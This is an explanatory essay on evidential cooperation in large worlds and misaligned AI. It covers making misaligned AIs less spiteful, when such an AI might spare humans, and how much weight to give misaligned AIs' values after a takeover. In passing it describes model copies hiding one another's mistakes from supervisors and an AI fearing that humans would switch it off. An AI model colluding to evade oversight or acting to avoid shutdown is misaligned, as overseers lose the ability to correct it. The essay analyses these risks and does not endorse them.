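Anyone who lets an AI make decisions for them is choosing a successor. If they follow EDT, they want the successor to help agents whose choices correlate with their own, not agents whose choices correlate only with the successor's, as in Finnveden's case of Alice and her machine.

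Suppose an AI's choices are mostly evidence about what other AIs do, while its builders' choices are evidence about what biological aliens do. If the AI practises ECL on its own account, it will help other AIs' values, but its builders would rather it helped the aliens' values. They would also want it to investigate which agents' choices give those agents evidence about what the builders do, since EDT gives the builders a reason to help those agents.

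This argument assumes that no civilisation can observe or predict which kind of AI the others have built. If civilisations can inspect each other's AIs, it may be better to build one that cooperates on its own account, because others may treat it differently. The builders may not know which situation they are in, which is another reason to leave the question open for as long as possible.

### Making a misaligned AI a better neighbour

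We can't leave things to later generations if an AI takes control from them. The AI's values will depend partly on how people trained it, and those people may not get a chance to correct its values. The reply to Wei Dai in the discussion under *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggested that we might still be able to make a misaligned AI more interested in ECL, if we have any influence over AIs that we don't fully control. Some modest traits may be no harder to instil than obedience, and one of them could survive even if obedience fails.

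Finnveden lists several changes that might make a misaligned AI treat other civilisations better, including those it meets in space and those whose existence it can only infer. He thinks ECL makes work on such changes about 1.5 to 10 times as important.

The simplest change is to avoid spite. Suppose an AI counts every unit that another civilisation loses as half a unit gained for itself. It will give up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other's, because by its own count it gains 0.5 overall. It will also turn down a trade that gives it 1 unit and the other civilisation 3. Without the spite, it has no reason to do either. Every civilisation it meets would gain from this, and so might humans. But if the training that removed spite also removed the AI's willingness to punish cheats, aggressive neighbours could take advantage of it.

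An AI can also have values that rule out compromise without wishing anyone harm. Suppose it sees no value in controlling only part of a region. It would rather fight with a 10% chance of winning the whole region than accept half for certain. If it valued half the region half as much as the whole, it would fight only if it had more than a 50% chance of winning, even if the fighting itself did it no harm. This change in values would benefit the AI's neighbours, and often the AI too. However, two AIs that are good at compromising could also agree to divide up a region in a way that harms a third party, as players i and j did to player k in Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL*.

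Nick Bostrom's idea of *value porosity* is more ambitious. An AI has porous values if other agents can easily influence it because they can promote its values while giving up little themselves. The reply to Wei Dai used the term more broadly and suggested making it more likely that a misaligned AI's values have diminishing returns.

Diminishing returns can give an AI a reason to cooperate with distant agents. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, and its utility in each region of the universe is the square root of the resources spent on paperclips there. If it spends everything on paperclips, it gets 10. If it gives 19 units to a distant agent's goal, it gets √81, or 9. The distant agent, who would otherwise make no paperclips, can spend 19 units on them and produce √19, or about 4.4. If these are the only two agents, the AI should help when its helping raises the probability that the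 other agent helps by at least 23 percentage points. If every unit were worth the same to the AI, it would give up 19 to get 19 and couldn't gain.

The returns have to diminish within each region separately. If the AI valued additional paperclips less as the total across the universe grew, a large universe might already contain as many as it cared about, leaving distant agents with nothing to offer it. Another drawback of porosity is that anyone can use it, so an AI that is easy to influence could end up working for agents whose goals are worse than its own.

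Finnveden also wants to prevent an AI from making bad decisions early on. He focuses on early decisions because we can more easily affect choices that are close in time to our own. An AI might later correct a poor estimate of what aliens want, but it can't take back a war or a binding threat. Everyone, including the AI, gains if it avoids these. But an AI trained to put off all commitments would put off good ones too. It might learn that it is in a strong position before it has committed to treating weaker agents fairly, and then have no reason to make that commitment.

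Finally, people could try to make a misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL itself. The AI would then have a reason to benefit civilisations it will never meet and to avoid harming what they value. That would be good for us if we care about those civilisations' values or have our own ECL reasons to serve them. But it may make little difference, because DiGiovanni's doubts about ECL also apply to AIs.

An AI that reasons this way may also cooperate with the wrong agents. Nguyen and colleagues describe three agents who could be copies of a future language model, each with a nearly identical prompt. They face different options and can't repay whoever helps them. Copy A chooses between clapping its hands, which gives money to another copy, and doing nothing. If A describes its choice as giving or keeping money, it can expect the others to describe theirs the same way, so all three can give without communicating.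 Such copies might also be able to hide one another's mistakes from the people supervising them. It therefore seems risky to encourage ECL in AI systems before anyone knows how to limit whom they cooperate with.

### When would a misaligned AI spare humans?

An AI that values only paperclips can follow the argument for ECL as well as a person can. In a model from Nguyen and colleagues that would apply to both, a million agents hold 100 value systems, with 10,000 agents per system. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or split $3 evenly among all 100 value systems. Its choice makes each agent who shares its values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 percentage points more likely.

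If the AI takes the dollar, it should expect about $21 to go towards paperclips. If it shares, it should expect about $30, so it should share.

But an AI that decides to share doesn't necessarily have a reason to spare *humans*. Finnveden thinks it might give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone, but only if some distant actors value preserving distant civilisations that haven't yet built advanced AI. Those actors would also have to prefer this to anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources.

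Suppose the resources of one solar system could either keep humanity alive or support newly created happy beings. Distant cooperators value the first at 5 units and the second at 8. An AI that wanted to please them would create the new beings. It would spare humans only if the cooperators valued the survival of an existing civilisation at more than 8. Many people would probably be horrified to learn that a distant AI had replaced its makers with happier creatures, and if distant cooperators feel the same way, the AI is more likely to spare humans.

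Leaving humans a solar system would be a small sacrifice of resources for a powerful AI, because it is a tiny part of what the AI could reach. The AI might worry more that the humans would switch it off or build a rival. It would also have to think of ECL before it had killed everyone. And if it cares only about its own surroundings, nothing that happens in another galaxy can compensate it for the risk of sparing them.

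Some of the distant actors could be extremely powerful. Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* relates the creation of AI to powers that may exist elsewhere in the cosmos. Members of this "host" could have superintelligent AI, self-replicating space probes and the ability to simulate huge numbers of human-like histories. Some might live under different physical laws that let them do things impossible in our universe.

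If such beings care about young civilisations, an AI on Earth has more to gain from sparing humanity. And if they can simulate histories like ours, they might predict whether the AI will spare humans and help it only if it will. This would be acausal trade, which, unlike ECL, doesn't require the two sides to reason similarly, so it might give the AI a reason to spare humans even if ECL alone doesn't.

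### Are our choices evidence about distant AIs?

If distant misaligned AIs can help our values, perhaps we should also help theirs. Finnveden considers this more speculative than helping biological aliens. The argument requires our decisions to be evidence about what the AIs decide, and the AIs' minds and situations probably differ from ours more than those of evolved aliens do. In a later post, he says that after more thought he might find cooperating with AIs just as reasonable.

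One argument for a link between human and AI choices is that good reasoning tends to converge. Nguyen and colleagues say that if there is a uniquely correct way to reason, we should expect agents to approach it, and that even if there isn't, successful agents will tend to reason in ways that work. They therefore expect some agents everywhere to cooperate with their copies, think through the implications, and discover something like ECL. They acknowledge that others dispute this.

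The argument is more convincing for exact copies than for agents with different values. An agent that never cooperates with its copies misses out on gains whenever it meets them, so it may learn from experience to cooperate. Nobody sees the gains from ECL, because they occur in places that will never be in contact. AIs that have learned to do what works might therefore agree on cooperating with copies but disagree on whether to cooperate with distant aliens.

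Tests on language models give some evidence of how existing AI systems reason. In 2024, Oesterheld and several colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Some questions had answers that all decision theorists would accept, and others asked for the model's view on points where decision theorists disagree. Views differed a good deal between models, but more capable models tended to favour EDT more, and views were consistent across different types of question.

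The results of the 2024 study fit the idea that better reasoners converge, but they are weak evidence for it. Different companies train their models on much of the same human writing, which may be why the models agree. The models in the study are also several generations old. A model that favours EDT in its answers might still ignore its copies when it has a task to finish. ECL also depends on AIs that other civilisations build, which may have learned from very different material.

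A difference in knowledge could also make the evidence one-sided. In Finnveden's example, Alice, Bob and Carol stand in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before deciding, each usually learns whether that person has paid, but knows little about the choice of the person on their left. Each therefore sees their own choice as evidence mainly about the person on their left, who can send them money. This gives each a reason to pay, even though they have almost no influence over the choice of the person they are helping.

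An advanced AI might know a great deal about how civilisations like ours behave, while we know almost nothing about how it behaves. Our choices could then give us evidence about the AI's choices, but the AI would learn almost nothing new about ours from its own choices. Finnveden concludes generally that you probably have no acausal reason to help an agent that doesn't see itself as having influence over you. In that case, we would have little such reason to help the AI.

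The AI might still have a reason to help us, because we see ourselves as having influence over it. But this works only if the chain of influence is circular or endless, so that the AI in turn has influence over someone who can further its values. A newly built AI that hasn't yet worked out what its makers' counterparts do would be a more promising partner for us, since it could still treat its own choices as evidence about ours.

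AI partners in ECL can also be nearby. A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs* objected that many people don't care about distant events. The reply was that this would indeed make ECL less relevant to them, with cooperation with future AI on Earth as one possible exception.

### Should we help misaligned AIs get what they want?

If our choices turn out to be evidence about what distant misaligned AIs choose, we could try to build AI that, should it end up misaligned, is more likely to succeed in promoting values those AIs share. Finnveden considers this a possible implication of ECL but finds it very hard to tell which changes would do good and which would do harm.

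Suppose a change in training would make a misaligned AI pursue a goal that many distant AIs share, and pursue it more effectively. The change is worth 10 units to those AIs and does us 1 unit of harm, perhaps because a more effective AI is harder to correct. If we give the AIs' values 5% of the weight of our own, the benefit counts as half a unit and we shouldn't make the change. If we give them 20%, it counts as 2 units and we should. Nobody can estimate the weight precisely enough to choose between these figures. The change might also harm evolved aliens, and the case for cooperating with them is stronger.

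Finnveden thinks the question may still be urgent. AI progress is fast, and he isn't fully confident that humanity will give power only to aligned systems, so people may soon have unusual opportunities to help or harm the values of misaligned AI. But acting quickly isn't much use if they don't know which changes help. Removing spite seems a safer first step, because it benefits many kinds of agents and doesn't require us to guess which goals distant AIs have.

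Giving some weight to misaligned AIs' values could also make an AI takeover less bad. If an AI seizes power and pursues goals that many distant ECL-minded AIs endorse, the outcome partly satisfies those AIs' values. Finnveden accepts this reasoning but doubts that it would cut the value of preventing misalignment by more than half. He would be surprised if ECL gave random AI values more than half the weight of our own. The argument also mainly concerns AIs that have universe-wide values and are sympathetic to ECL, and many misaligned AIs may lack one or both of these traits.

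If we gave every misaligned AI's values 50% as much weight as our own, preventing a takeover would be half as valuable as if we gave them none. If the weight were 10%, and only 30% of misaligned AIs had values that qualified for it, prevention would keep 97% of its value. Both figures assume that the AI would use the universe as well by its own standards as we would by ours. If it would waste much of what it controlled, the reduction would be smaller.

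ECL also slightly weakens the case for preventing other kinds of extinction. The two effects may not cancel exactly, because an extinct civilisation leaves space for its neighbours, while a misaligned AI may fill that space.

Finnveden illustrates the difference with a civilisation that shifts its efforts towards preventing AI takeover. This lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.1% and raises the chance of extinction from other causes by 0.1001%. The civilisation is therefore 0.0001% less likely to survive, but in 0.1% of cases it leaves behind empty space instead of space controlled by an AI. The shift is worthwhile if empty space is better than AI-controlled space by more than about a thousandth of the value of the civilisation's survival.
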